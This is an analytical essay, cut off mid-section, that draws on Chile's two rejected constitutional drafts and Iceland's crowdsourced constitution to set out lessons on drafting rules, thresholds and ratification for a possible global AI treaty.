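# Lessons from failed constitution-drafting processes for a global AI charter

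## How a constitution or a treaty is drafted and adopted

A constitution is a country's basic law. It sets up the institutions of government, divides power among them and usually lists the people's rights. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Both start as drafts, many of which never become law.

Early public enthusiasm has been a poor guide to which draft constitutions are adopted. The legal scholars Verdugo and García-Huidobro (2023) open *How do constitution-making processes fail* with Chile, where 78% of voters asked in 2020 for a new constitution to replace the one enacted under General Pinochet's dictatorship. Two years later, 62% rejected the resulting draft. Turnout rose from 51% to 86% between the two votes. The political theorist Hélène Landemore describes a similar failure in *The Icelandic experience challenges the view that constitutional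 process must be exclusionary*. Two thirds of Iceland's voters approved a draft in October 2012, but it stalled in parliament the next spring.

Small groups working behind closed doors have written some of the constitutions that lasted. This was once the common method, and the groups were all male, as Yanina Welp notes in *Hopes and limits of deliberative and democratic constitution-making*. American occupation officials wrote the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in little more than a week, according to *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, a chapter from the team behind a large database of national constitutions. Japan still uses it. But drafting behind closed doors does not guarantee that a constitution will last. A new Romanian cabinet announced a drafting commission on 12 February 1938, and a text appeared on 21 February. A referendum followed on 24 February, with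 oral voting under a state of siege, and the royal dictatorship it ushered in was brief.

Verdugo and García-Huidobro complain that most scholars study processes that ended with an enacted text, and that failures are more common than a reader of that literature would expect.

### From mandate to fallback

Constitutions and treaties pass through much the same stages, and a draft can die at any of them.

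The process begins when an authority with the power to start it issues a mandate. This is a set of instructions that creates the drafting body (the convention, assembly, council or conference that writes the text) and defines what that body may change. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the social theorist Jon Elster calls such instructions upstream constraints because the drafters receive them before the work begins.

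An assembly's instructions may not constrain it much. When the Western Allies had West Germany write a constitution after the Second World War, they told the assembly to leave most powers with the states, since they feared a strong central government. They also wanted a referendum at the end. The Germans resisted part of the first demand and all of the second. They argued that a referendum would give the Communists an opening for propaganda, which carried weight after the Communist coup in Prague in February 1948. Elster thinks assemblies usually win such contests. Nobody convenes an assembly unless the old regime has failed, so he asks, "why should the assembly respect its instructions?"

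Scope creep is the growth of a draft beyond what its mandate or its ratifiers asked for. A draft that grows this way can still be adopted. The American convention of 1787 had instructions to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation but wrote a new constitution instead, and the states ratified it.

Then somebody must choose the drafters. A government can appoint them, a parliament can do the drafting itself, or voters can elect a special assembly. Another option is a citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Before any of this, there may be an entry referendum, which is a popular vote on whether to start drafting and sometimes on who should draft.

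Elster mainly worries about self-dealing at this stage. A parliament that writes a constitution tends to give itself a large role, as he thinks the Polish one did in 1921 and the French one in 1946, so he prefers a specially convened assembly with no ordinary laws to pass. Elster (2008), in *The Optimal Design of a Constitution-making Process*, recommends an assembly large enough to prevent bargaining and small enough for a genuine exchange of views. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he adds Jeremy Bentham's 1788 observation that each vote weighs less in a bigger assembly, which gives each member less reason to use it well. Kenya may have reached the upper limit, with more than 600 delegates and two bodies producing drafts; one critic blamed the numbers for an incoherent text. A dispute over the choice of members can also end the process early. In April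 2012 Egypt's Supreme Administrative Court struck down the country's constituent assembly as politically unrepresentative.

Treaty-making is simpler here because each state picks its own delegates and gives them credentials. The glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines credentials as the document that authorises a delegation to attend a conference and, where necessary, to negotiate and adopt a text. Diplomats who depart from their instructions can expect to hear from their government, so a treaty conference has much less freedom to rewrite its mandate than the West Germans had.

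Outsiders tend to know least about the drafting stage. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, the opening chapter of a comparative volume, points out that committees settle many of the crucial questions before the full assembly sees them, and that committees and political parties are both "black boxes" to researchers. Drafting typically takes about ten months, but Myanmar's generals took seventeen years over the 2008 constitution.

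The next step is adoption, the vote or agreement by which the drafters approve their own text. The adoption threshold is the share of votes this requires within the drafting body. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, sets default rules in Article 9. All the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent to it, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses a different rule. The threshold matters because a unanimity rule makes every participant a possible holdout, a state or group whose refusal blocks or weakens a text.

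Adoption fixes the wording of a text, but the text has no legal force until it is ratified. The ratification threshold is the number of votes or states needed for this. For a constitution, the ratifier may be a parliament, the member states of a federation, or the public in an exit referendum, a popular vote on the finished text. Drafters who know who must approve their work have to write with those people's preferences in mind, which Elster calls a downstream constraint. They may not do this well, and a referendum gives them little help because voters can only accept or reject the whole text.

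Even when nobody cheats, a drafting process can let one side adopt a text alone. Suppose a country has 1,000 eligible voters, and only 450 of them vote in the election for a 90-seat drafting body. Reformist lists get 300 votes and cautious lists get 150. Seats are allocated in proportion to votes, so the reformists win 60 and the cautious side wins 30. Adopting a draft takes two thirds of the seats, which is 60, so the reformists pass one without any votes from the other side.

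Voting is compulsory in the exit referendum that follows, and 850 people take part. The 300 reformist voters vote yes and the 150 cautious ones vote no. The other 400, who did not vote when the country elected its drafters, are warier as a group, with 100 voting yes and 300 voting no. The draft loses by 450 to 400, although two thirds of the drafters supported it.

The result can be worse if the draft contains three contentious articles, each of which leads a different 40 of the 300 reformist voters to vote against it. Each article has the support of 260 reformists, so a drafter looking at them one at a time would see no danger. Together they lose the draft 120 votes, and it is defeated by 570 to 280, with about 67% against.

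Treaties have a ratification stage too, but governments sign first, and signing usually commits them to little. Where a treaty is subject to ratification, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, signature expresses a willingness to continue the process and obliges the state in good faith not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. The state consents to the treaty later, commonly after a vote in the national legislature. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force and starts to bind them. The text normally specifies how many ratifications that takes, and sometimes which states must be among them.

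If ratification fails, the existing rules stay in force as the fallback. The fallback affects every earlier stage, because people compare each proposal with what they would have without it. Where the existing rules are tolerable, nobody needs to compromise. Elster points to Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where efforts to write a new constitution never got properly started because nothing made them urgent. He sees a paradox in this, since a crisis creates the will to write a constitution but also the fear, haste and threats that make it hard to write a good one.

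Rejecting a draft does not always leave the old order in place for long. French voters turned down a draft constitution in May 1946, and another assembly wrote the one that founded the Fourth Republic. Israel's founders could not agree on whether a constitution was wise. Some thought a young and changeable society needed the stability, while others feared how a reactionary supreme court might use a rigid text. Since 1950 the Israeli parliament has instead passed a series of basic laws, which serve many of the functions of a constitution.

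### When to let the public in

Elster proposes a process shaped like an hourglass. Citizens debate widely before the assembly meets, a small group writes the draft, and citizens debate widely again before a referendum. *When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) disputes this model on statistical grounds. It traces the model to Elster's view that few of the public's ideas survive into a final draft, but that the prospect of ratification influences the drafters anyway.

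Elster defends the narrow middle, where delegates debate in private, by comparing how they behave with and without an audience. In private, he reasons, they feel less need to present their proposals as good for everyone, so they bargain more, but they can also change their minds without losing face. In public, the bargaining is hidden, and delegates become stubborn and grandstand. His evidence comes mostly from two assemblies of the 1780s. The Philadelphia convention met in secret, and its members changed their positions during debate. The French assembly of 1789 met before spectators, and radicals there insisted on roll-call votes so that lists of their opponents could circulate in Paris. Many deputies voted against their convictions out of fear. In some twenty thousand pages of French records, Elster found no publicly expressed change of opinion, although he allows that he may have missed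 some.

He thinks Philadelphia had too little publicity and Paris too much, and that Spain in 1978 may have come closer to the right balance. The Spanish framers kept committee proceedings secret and let parties submit drafts of single provisions but not of a whole rival constitution. Because several big questions were open at once (the Church, the autonomy of the provinces, economic policy), parties could give way on one to gain on another.

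Landemore objects to the narrow middle, arguing that the writing stage can be open to the public and that the text can gain from it. Iceland's drafters published twelve successive drafts and took comments from anyone, and a proposal on Facebook led to an article on the right to internet access. She attributes the draft's defeat to other causes, including poor planning, the need for approval by two successive parliaments, and the drafters' stance as outsiders in conflict with the country's institutions.

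Elster and Landemore are partly addressing different questions. Elster cares most about whether the drafters argue honestly, and Landemore about whose ideas reach them. Her example shows that a crowd can contribute something to a draft. It is much weaker evidence that open drafting helps a text become law, since this draft didn't, and she says herself that the council lacked the time, tools and training to process what the public sent in. Elster concedes that his own evidence, the historical record, is mostly anecdotal, and that it can help identify mechanisms that may be at work but not measure their net effect.

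### Whom the text binds

The most important difference between a constitution and a treaty is that a constitution binds the minority that voted against it, while a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. If 51% of Chilean voters had approved the proposed constitution in 2022, it would have bound the other 49% too. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rule that a treaty creates no duties for states outside it without their consent. A state that is outvoted at the conference can therefore carry on as before, and so can a state that votes for the treaty but never ratifies it.

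In a country that ratifies its constitution by referendum, a large enough majority can outvote the holdouts. When states negotiate a treaty, the majority can only go ahead without them, and whether that is worth doing depends on who they are. A weapons ban achieves very little, for example, if the only two states that own the weapon don't ratify it. Treaty drafters often respond by asking for less at the start. A framework convention is a treaty of general duties to which states can add detailed protocols or annexes later, so reluctant governments can join before the more demanding obligations are settled.

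A global AI charter here means a written treaty, open to every state, that would set common rules for developing and using artificial intelligence and bind the governments that ratify it. It would not be a constitution for the world. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists charters among its key terms alongside conventions and protocols, and the best-known example, the Charter of the United Nations, is a treaty that states had to ratify. No global AI charter exists, though there are proposals for one, some talks, and a convention from the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation. For now, the fallback is each government's own laws and the voluntary promises of AI companies.

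## Chile's two rejected constitutions, 2019–2023

In November 2019, Chilean politicians agreed to start drafting a new constitution. If the process failed, the constitution of 1980 would stay in force. A commission under General Pinochet's junta had written it in secret, and the plebiscite that approved it did not meet minimal standards of fairness (Larrain, Negretto and Voigt, *How not to write a constitution*, 2023). Later reforms, above all in 1989 and 2005, removed most of its authoritarian provisions. But the president still controlled much of what Congress could do, and many important laws needed more than a simple majority. Jaime Guzmán, Pinochet's main legal adviser, wrote in 1979 that the constitution should leave his opponents so few options that they would govern much as he would (quoted in Couso, *Chile's Failed Attempt to Get a New Constitution*). President Michelle Bachelet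 sent Congress a replacement near the end of her term in 2018, but Congress never debated it.

In October 2019 a 30-peso (about four US cents) rise in the Santiago metro fare set off mass fare-dodging, then riots and huge demonstrations over pensions, health care and education. The government imposed the first curfew since the dictatorship. On 15 November the leaders of most parties, from the conservative UDI to part of the new left, signed an agreement to let voters decide on a new constitution. The Communist Party refused to sign.

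### The bargain of November 2019

García-Huidobro (2023), in *Elite non-cooperation in polarized democracies*, interprets the agreement as political insurance. The right-wing parties faced more than a million people on the streets and opposition parties that had declared, three days earlier, that the protesters were already making a constitution. The right therefore gave up its strongest bargaining advantage by agreeing that delegates would start from a blank page, so no article of the 1980 text would survive merely because they failed to agree on a replacement. In return, every article would need the votes of two thirds of the drafting body, which would let a party bloc with just over a third of the seats block any article it opposed.

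The mandate set strict procedural rules but few limits on content. The drafters had nine months, with a possible extension to twelve, and voters would then decide on the draft in an exit referendum with compulsory voting. The text had to keep Chile a democratic republic and respect its treaties and final court judgments. The drafting body followed this mandate almost exactly, so Chile is a case of scope creep only in the sense that the draft went further than voters wanted.

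The parties could not agree on who should draft the constitution, so they left that choice to the entry referendum. Voters could choose a convention made up entirely of elected delegates or a mixed body with half its seats reserved for members of Congress. In October 2020, 78% voted for a new constitution and about 80% chose the fully elected convention.

Congress had meanwhile changed the rules for electing delegates. In March 2020 it guaranteed equal numbers of men and women and let independents run on their own lists, on the same footing as parties. In December 2020 it reserved 17 seats for Indigenous peoples.

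### Who won the seats

Voters elected the delegates in May 2021. Voting was voluntary, and turnout was 41.5%. Larrain and colleagues count 104 delegates without a party among the 155. Of these, 48 ran outside the party lists, 39 ran on party lists without being members, and 17 held the Indigenous seats.

The right ran as a single coalition and came first, but its 37 seats, or 24%, fell short of the 52 needed to block an article. Six months later much the same parties won 43.9% of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, a share that would have given them 68 convention seats. The comparison is rough because the chamber had no independent lists or reserved seats. But the right had also won 46.4% of the chamber in 2017, so its convention result looks like the exception. In May 2021 it was hurt by the unpopularity of President Sebastián Piñera, whom it had backed, and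 it had no reforms of its own to offer in an election about reform.

The two-thirds rule had an effect its designers had not intended. Without the right's votes, the other 118 delegates had to find 104 votes among themselves, so any 15 of them could block an article. The People's List, a group of left-wing independents with roots in the 2019 protests, had 24 seats and the Indigenous delegates had 17, so either group could hold out for its own demands. One delegate recalled Indigenous colleagues refusing to vote for abortion rights unless others voted for Indigenous property rights. The moderate left could have sought votes from the right but feared losing the radicals' support.

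Fernando Atria, an influential left-wing delegate, later wrote in a passage that Couso quotes that shutting out the right had worked inside the convention but failed at the referendum. In hindsight, he thought his group should have refused to go on without a wider conversation, even at the risk of having no draft. Soon after the delegates were elected, Daniel Stingo, one of those with the most votes, had said on television that "those of us who won represent the people" and that the rest would have to join in.

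### How the articles passed

The convention divided its subject matter among seven committees, and delegates chose which to join. Environmental activists tended to join the environment committee. Committees approved articles by simple majority and sent them to the plenary, the full convention, where each needed two thirds. *It's the procedures, stupid* (Ginsburg and Álvarez 2023) explains why the two rules worked badly together. If delegates' views run from 0 to 100, a two-thirds rule lets through only proposals near the middle, since any third of the delegates can block the others, but a committee of enthusiasts voting by simple majority can approve something far from the middle.

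In February 2022, the committee on the political system voted 13 to 12 to abolish the Senate. Those 13 delegates were about 8% of the convention, and the proposal had no chance of getting the 104 votes it needed in the plenary. The committee dropped it before its first report, and the final draft kept a second chamber. But Chileans had already spent weeks arguing about the end of the Senate, and the argument affected later negotiations.

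The plenary then rejected 93 of the 95 articles in that first report. The two it kept declared Chile a plurinational state (one made up of several nations, including the Indigenous ones) and recognised Indigenous self-determination. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo (2023), in *Chile's failed constitutional intent*, think the rejections were partly a tactic by moderates. Moderates let radical articles through the committee, then withdrew their support on the floor, sometimes voting with the right, until only proposals near the centre remained. This got the text finished on time, but the process looked chaotic to people following the news, and many were following because the convention broadcast its sessions live.

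Larrain and colleagues blame the voting rules for this spectacle, while Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo see a sensible tactic that badly damaged the convention's public image. The two accounts are compatible, because the moderates would have had less to undo in public if committees had also needed a two-thirds majority.

The delegates also never debated the constitution as one document. Once an article had passed, they could not reopen it. A committee had about three weeks at the end to harmonise the pieces, which contained nearly a hundred inconsistencies and errors, but it could not rewrite the substance. The delegates held no final vote on the whole text because many feared that it would give opponents one more chance to kill the process. Ginsburg and Álvarez regard the lack of a final vote as the worst mistake and believe that holding one could have changed the outcome.

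A final vote on the whole text might not have changed the outcome, because the left and centre-left together had more than two thirds of the seats and would probably have passed it. But the prospect of that vote might have helped earlier, by giving moderates a reason to consider the articles as a whole.

Live broadcasting gave delegates an audience to perform for. Some came dressed as a dinosaur or as the cartoon character Pikachu, and one sang an altered national anthem. The convention's secretary, unaware that his microphone was on, asked the chair what they were going to do about "this circus". More seriously, Rodrigo Rojas Vade, who had campaigned as a cancer patient for better health care, admitted in September 2021 that he did not have cancer.

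Chile's experience gives some support to Elster's warning that an audience makes it harder to change one's mind. One delegate said in a 2022 interview that they had liked several right-wing proposals but could not vote for them, because everyone would immediately have criticised the vote. This is one person's testimony, and the pressure may have come as much from colleagues as from viewers.

### Could parties have done better?

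Larrain and colleagues' main lesson is that political parties should do the negotiating. A party has positions on many questions, so it can give way on water rights to gain something on the courts. Its leaders can commit their members' votes. It also expects to sit in parliaments governed by the new rules, so it has some reason to write rules that work and to keep its promises. When the negotiations end, it can persuade its voters to support the result.

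Most independents had stood for a single cause, and groups that won seats together tended to split up afterwards. The mandate made this worse by barring delegates from running for office for a year afterwards. The ban was meant to discourage self-dealing, but it removed the usual political incentive to do favours in the hope of having them returned later. Larrain and colleagues suggest that delegates who would never govern may also have wanted to constrain those who would, and that this is one reason the draft was so long.

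The economist Dennis Mueller had argued for electing individuals rather than parties, because parties care too much about their own future under the new rules. In Chile, individuals without parties proved no more impartial, because they were attached to causes, which are difficult to compromise on. Ginsburg and Álvarez note that delegates from an old party, the Socialists, played a central role in getting the draft finished.

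### A draft loses its public

Support for approving the future constitution averaged 56% in January 2022, before the public had seen any committee's articles. It fell to 47% in February and 35% in May, while the plenary was voting on the committees' reports. In April, President Gabriel Boric, a left-winger elected in December, urged the convention to seek broader agreement. The convention carried on much as before and published the finished text, with 388 provisions, on 4 July.

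Larrain and colleagues attribute this calm to the fact that most delegates probably never thought voters might go back to the 1980 constitution. Nearly four fifths of voters had chosen to replace it, and the country had just elected Boric. On 4 September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the draft, on a turnout of about 86%. Voters have rejected only 6% of the new constitutions put to them since 1789, according to figures that Ginsburg and Álvarez cite.

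### The voters who chose and the voters who judged

Turnout in the 2022 referendum was roughly double that in the election of delegates, and the new voters differed from those who had chosen the convention. This could have had a large effect on the result. In 2020, 78% of voters backed a new constitution on a 51% turnout, so about 40% of the whole electorate had voted for one and 11% against. In 2022, about 53% of the electorate voted to reject the draft.

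Turnout rose by 35 points between the 2020 and 2022 referendums. Even if every new voter and everyone who voted no in 2020 had rejected the draft, they would have made up only 46% of the electorate, about seven points less than the share that rejected it. At least one in six of the people who voted for a new constitution in 2020 must therefore have rejected the draft.

Survey answers suggest that far more than one in six changed sides. In an online sample of Chileans who voted in 2022, 80% of those who had skipped the election of delegates rejected the draft or spoiled their ballot, as did 51% of those who had voted both times. About half of all actual 2022 voters had skipped the delegate election, and weighting the two groups equally gives roughly 66%, close to the actual result. If these figures are right, the convention had lost half of the voters who had elected it by September, and compulsory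 voting turned a near tie into a heavy defeat.

Contreras Aguirre and Morales compare the 2020 and 2022 referendums in *Masking turnout inequality* and find that compulsory voting also reduced the class bias in turnout, so the larger electorate was more representative in that respect. Its size should not have surprised anybody, since the rule was in place before the first delegate was elected. Larrain and colleagues recommend using the same voting rule at the start and the end. That seems right, but a draft that had lost half of its early supporters was in trouble under any rule.

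### Did the bargain break before the drafting began?

García-Huidobro traces the failure to the party leaders of 2019. He argues that putting two rival kinds of drafting body on the ballot hid a disagreement they needed to settle, and that some parties took this as permission to reopen other points. Right-wing negotiators had rejected gender parity and Indigenous seats during the original talks, but both came back in Congress within months, together with the lists for independents. The leader of one left-wing party later admitted that when her side realised it would not get the Indigenous seats, it decided to leave them for a later debate. UDI called the changes a breach of the agreement, and in García-Huidobro's account, much of the right believed from then on that it had lost its insurance.

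His evidence is the legislative record and what negotiators said, and it shows well enough that the right felt cheated. His case for a link to the entry referendum is weaker. The law on parity and independents came in March 2020, seven months before the referendum, so the vote itself cannot have reopened the bargain, though its place in the agreement may have encouraged people to think that nothing was settled. Part of the right also went along with the new rules. The insurance failed because the right won too few seats. The lists for independents affected that result, and low turnout probably did too.

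García-Huidobro also describes a second bargain, which bears more directly on the exit referendum. As support for the convention fell in 2022, the right and the centre-left agreed to lower the majority needed to amend the 1980 constitution, to reassure people who wanted change but disliked the draft. Until then, a vote to reject had looked like a vote for Pinochet's rules with their old vetoes. Now it meant keeping rules that Congress could amend more easily. Opponents of the draft also used part of their television time to promise a fresh start if it lost. Voters seem to have believed them, since 79% still told pollsters after the referendum that they wanted a different constitution.

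### Too far to the left?

Alemán and Navia (2023) argue more simply, in *Chile's Failed Constitution*, that the proposal failed because it was radical and out of step with most Chileans. It would have made abortion a constitutional right in a country that had only recently legalised it in three circumstances. Critics attacked the draft's separate Indigenous justice system, its rights for nature and what they saw as weaker protection for property owners facing expropriation.

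Plurinationality is the best-documented case. Among survey respondents, 20% of those who rejected the draft supported plurinationality, compared with 59% of those who approved the draft. Article 79, on Indigenous rights to land and resources, passed the plenary although 47 delegates voted against it or abstained, only a few short of the number needed to block it. It would have failed if the right had held its usual share of seats. Heiss and Suárez-Cao (2024) point out in *Constitution-Making in the 21st Century* that even Indigenous voters did not approve the draft as a whole.

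It is hard to separate voters' reactions to the convention's draft from their reactions to its delegates' conduct, because the articles and the quarrels reached the public in the same weeks. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo cite a survey by the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a Chilean think tank, in which people who had voted to reject the draft gave the way the delegates worked as their main reason. People may find it easier to say that the delegates behaved badly than to name an article they disliked, and the delegates' conduct may also have made them believe the worst about the articles. Either way, to win the vote, the drafters would have had to give up some of what they wanted or appear more willing to do so.

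### Crime, the economy, the president and false claims

Bunker (2025), in *Understanding Rejection*, adds that the economy was unstable and crime was high, so voters with immediate worries had little patience for an ambitious redesign of institutions. Alemán and Navia point to the falling popularity of Boric, the draft's best-known supporter. This probably made the defeat larger, but it cannot have started the decline in support for the draft, which had already dropped nine points by February, before Boric took office in March.

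The Carnegie Endowment (2022) records false reports on social media that the constitution would permit abortion up to the ninth month of pregnancy. Others claimed that people would lose their homes or pension savings. Political scientists writing on the website Good Authority list disinformation campaigns among the causes of the rejection, alongside Boric's ratings and the change in voting rules, and note that voters seemed to respond more to negative information than to positive. A text of 388 provisions is easy to misrepresent because few people will read it to check.

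Although Couso is sympathetic to the draft, he thinks it would be a mistake to regard fake news as decisive. The timing supports his view, since rejection had moved ahead in the polls by April, months before the official campaign. Nobody has shown how many votes the false claims changed.

### The second attempt

Party leaders took the defeat as a vote for moderate change and designed a new process accordingly. Their December 2022 agreement began with twelve binding principles for the drafters, including a unitary state and a two-chamber Congress. Most resembled the existing constitution. The main new principle, a commitment to a "social and democratic state", was the left's chief gain.

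Congress appointed 24 experts to write a first draft and 14 lawyers to rule on whether later proposals respected the principles. Voters then elected a Constitutional Council of 50 members, plus Indigenous members in proportion to the votes they received, which gave them one seat. Independents could run only on party lists. The council could approve or change the experts' draft by a three-fifths vote. There was no entry referendum this time.

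| | First process, 2019–2022 | Second process, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on content | Few: democratic republic, treaties, court judgments | Twelve agreed principles |
| Starting point | Blank page | Draft by 24 experts |
| Elected drafters | 155 | 50, plus one Indigenous seat |
| Voting to choose them | Voluntary, 41.5% turnout | Compulsory, about 85% turnout |
| Independents | Own lists allowed | Party lists only |
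| Adoption threshold | Two thirds, article by article | Three fifths |
| Dominant bloc | Left, with over two thirds | Right, with about two thirds |
| Exit referendum | 38% for, 62% against | 44% for, 56% against |

All 24 experts endorsed the finished draft, including those chosen by the Communists and by the far-right Republican Party. Parties of the left had chosen twelve of them and parties of the right the other twelve, so each side needed at least three votes from the other to reach three fifths. Soto, the commission's vice-president, writes in *Two Drafts, Three Referendums, and Four Lessons for Constitution-making from Chile* that the members could compromise only because much of the negotiation was private. Couso attributes the agreement to the even split and to the fact that nobody yet knew who would win the council election.

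The council election came on 7 May 2023. Killings of police officers had dominated the news in the weeks before, and the campaign was mostly about crime and immigration. Republicans won 23 seats (Soto counts 22), the traditional right 11 and the left 16, so the right as a whole held more than three fifths of the seats. The Republicans, now the largest party in the council, had refused to sign the agreement that created it, and their leader, José Antonio Kast, had declared the constitutional project dead on the night of the 2022 referendum.

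The council then repeated much of the convention's pattern, with the right in control instead of the left. The Republicans alone proposed more than 400 amendments to the experts' draft, on subjects including abortion, the right to strike, property and gender parity. The centre-right parties resisted at first and then went along. One Republican councillor asked why a majority should have to reach agreements with a minority, an attitude similar to Stingo's two years earlier.

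On 17 December 2023 voters rejected the council's text by 55.8% to 44.2%, with turnout of about 85%. International IDEA's *Chile* (2023) reports that critics of the draft had feared for women's rights and the secular character of the state.

### Which explanations survive

The second process failed even though it corrected most of the faults that scholars had found in the first. Larrain and colleagues, writing before the vote, thought the new design had raised the chances of success, and the Carnegie Endowment had judged it unlikely that Chile's leaders would repeat their mistakes. The process had party lists, a coherent first draft, tighter limits on content, less publicity, and compulsory voting both in the election of drafters and in the final referendum. The faults it corrected therefore cannot be necessary for a defeat, although they may well have contributed to the first one. The margin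 of defeat shrank from 24 points to 12, but too much else had changed by then to say why.

García-Huidobro's specific culprit, the entry referendum, was absent too. His broader point, that rival parties must protect one another's core interests, comes out stronger.

Government unpopularity is the weakest explanation for the rejections. Boric's coalition campaigned against the second draft, so voters who wanted to punish him had reason to approve it. His approval stayed at around 30% through 2023 while opposition to the text climbed.

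Soto suggests that voters were tired after a decade of constitutional argument and in the habit of voting no to whatever the political class proposes. There is some evidence for this. The Loop's *Engaging Chile's neglected voters could have avoided constitutional defeat* reports that most of the country's communes, its smallest administrative units, rejected both drafts. The two no votes also add up to 118%, so if roughly the same people voted each time, at least 18% must have rejected both a left-wing and a right-wing constitution, enough to decide either referendum. But between 58% and 64% of Chileans still told pollsters in the second half of 2023 that they wanted a new constitution, which suggests they were more tired of the drafters than of the idea of a new constitution.

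In each elected body, one side of politics could meet the adoption threshold without the other, and it used that power to write a text for its own supporters. Reveles Vázquez (2025), in *Confrontación por el cambio institucional en Chile*, also attributes both rejections to the conduct of the majorities. The vote totals fit this explanation well. About 37% of the electorate voted for the right's lists in May 2023, and about 36% voted for its draft in December. Polls leaned towards approval while the experts were at work and turned against it soon after the council took over.

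The case for parties needs qualifying, because parties ran both bodies in 2023 and only one body compromised. The experts, twelve on each side, could bargain because their parties had programmes, leaders and a future in parliament, but they had to bargain because neither side could win alone. The Republicans had the same advantages but did not need to bargain. They were also competing with the traditional right for voters, so refusing to compromise may have helped them even if the draft lost.

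A supermajority rule protects a minority only if the minority has enough seats to block a proposal, and an election can always leave it with too few. The default two-thirds rule at treaty conferences has the same weakness, though there the result would be fewer ratifications.

The evidence for all this is two cases and one commission. Voters never voted on the experts' draft, which might also have lost, since a text that every party can accept may excite nobody. The commission had both private talks and an even split, so it is unclear which helped more.

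After the second defeat, the government and all the major parties pledged not to call a third process, and none has followed. The 1980 constitution, amended many times, remains in force. Soto thought the political system and the judiciary needed reform, but he expected Congress to find even piecemeal changes difficult with two election years ahead. The most significant constitutional change to come out of the four years of drafting is still the lower amendment threshold, which Congress adopted in 2022 to make it easier for voters to reject the first draft.

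## Iceland's crowdsourced constitution

Iceland's voters, unlike Chile's, who rejected both of their drafts, approved their draft constitution by two to one. But only parliament could enact it, and parliament never voted on the full text.

The constitution Iceland set out to replace dates from 1944, when the country ended its union with Denmark. The economist Thorvaldur Gylfason, who later helped write the new draft, complains in openDemocracy's *Democracy on ice* that politicians hastily adapted the 1944 text from an 1874 one and then spent nearly seventy years promising a proper revision. In October 2008 the country's three largest banks collapsed, and the crisis affected most of its roughly 320,000 people. Protesters banged pots and pans outside parliament until the government, led by the centre-right Independence Party, fell. The Social Democrats and the Left-Green Movement took over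 under Jóhanna Sigurðardóttir and won 34 of the 63 seats in the April 2009 election.

### Choosing the drafters

In June 2010 parliament passed an act creating a consultative assembly of 25 people to revise the constitution. MPs from every party except the Independence Party supported the plan, according to nordics.info's *Iceland’s Constitutional Revision and the “New Constitution”*. The mandate listed eight topics, including democratic participation and the management of natural resources. The act barred the president, ministers and MPs from standing for the assembly and required assembly members to follow only their own convictions.

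In November 2010, before the drafting began, 950 citizens chosen by lot met for a day as a National Assembly, modelled on a larger one that activists had organised a year earlier. They asked for a new constitution, equal voting rights and national ownership of natural resources. A committee of seven experts then gave the drafters a 700-page collection that summarised the assembly's conclusions and included two complete draft constitutions.

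On 27 November voters elected the 25 drafters from 522 candidates, all running as individuals. In January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election because of faults in the ballot papers and voting booths. Nobody had alleged fraud or shown that the faults changed the result. Gylfason points out that the three people who complained had links to the Independence Party, and that its ministers had appointed five of the six judges. These connections make a political motive plausible but don't prove one.

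In March, parliament appointed the 25 winners to a Constitutional Council instead of holding a second election. One declined, and the next candidate took the seat. This saved months, but the drafters owed their seats to a parliamentary majority. The legal scholar Björg Thorarensen, in *Why the making of a crowd-sourced Constitution in Iceland failed*, argues that the council never recovered the popular legitimacy of the original assembly, and that the Independence Party's resistance then made it look like one side's project. Its membership is still disputed. Guðmundsdóttir (2026), in the opinion piece *Stóra Stjórnarskrármálið*, describes the drafters as mainly well-known people and activists working while the country was still in shock. Gylfason stresses that most of the candidates had no particular party or special interest behind them.

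The council met in April 2011 and soon decided to write a new constitution instead of revising the old one. This may have exceeded its mandate, but the members disagreed about what the mandate meant. Some thought parliament would simply approve their text, while others expected it to make large changes. On 29 July, all 25 members voted for the draft.

The draft kept Iceland a parliamentary democracy. Its main changes were equal weight for every vote, more referendums, freedom of information, environmental rights, and a rule that natural resources belonged to the nation and that anyone exploiting them had to pay in full. This rule mattered most to the fishing industry, since the state had given vessel owners valuable quotas almost free of charge.

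### What the public sent in

The council streamed its plenary meetings online and published a new draft about once a week. People could comment on Facebook, write to members or post a formal proposal on the council's website. One member compared the method to programming, where repeated testing finds bugs before they become hidden in the program.

The council received 323 formal proposals, and its subcommittees had to consider and debate each one. The council had no procedure for the thousands of comments on social media, so these affected the text only if a member raised them.

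The political scientist Alexander Hudson (2017), in *Does Public Participation Really Matter?*, measured how much the proposals changed the draft. He excluded posts by foreigners and simple compliments, leaving 311 of the 323. He translated these by machine, sorted them by topic, and used text-comparison software to find every change in wording between successive drafts. He counted a proposal as successful if it contained a specific demand or complaint and a matching change followed.

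By this test, 29 proposals, or 9.3%, changed the constitution, though the council never copied anyone's exact words. On 21 June, for instance, a woman posted a proposal about free access to information that cited a recent United Nations report on the internet. Three days later, the draft contained a right to internet access. Another person then asked for uncensored access, and the draft of 12 July made it "unrestricted".

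Some proposals covered several topics, so Hudson's breakdown by subject has 404 entries:

| Subject | Proposals | Led to a change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 133 | 19 | 14% |
| Direct democracy | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| Cultural issues | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Parliament, executive, courts and elections | 168 | 3 | 2% |
| Oversight bodies and amendment rules | 23 | 0 | 0% |

People commented most on how the country should elect and organise its government, but their comments changed almost nothing in those areas. Hudson argues that a drafter can add a right without disturbing the rest of the text, whereas a new electoral system creates winners and losers, attracts contradictory proposals and requires changes elsewhere. Proposals from organised groups did no better than those from individuals.

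### How far to trust the 10%

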